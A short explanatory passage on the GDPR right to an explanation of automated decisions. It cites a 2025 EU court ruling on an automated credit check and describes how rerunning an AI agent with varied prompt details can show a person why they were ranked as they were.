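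The GDPR already gives people a similar right. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, so a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation. It added that telling them how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

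Rerunning an agent can supply that information. If the caller ranks ninth or lower in 18 of 20 reruns with "second floor" in the prompt, and in the top three in 17 of 20 with "ground floor", the office can tell her that the wrong floor probably kept her from ranking near the top of the list. She can understand that, and ask the office to correct the record, without knowing anything about language models.
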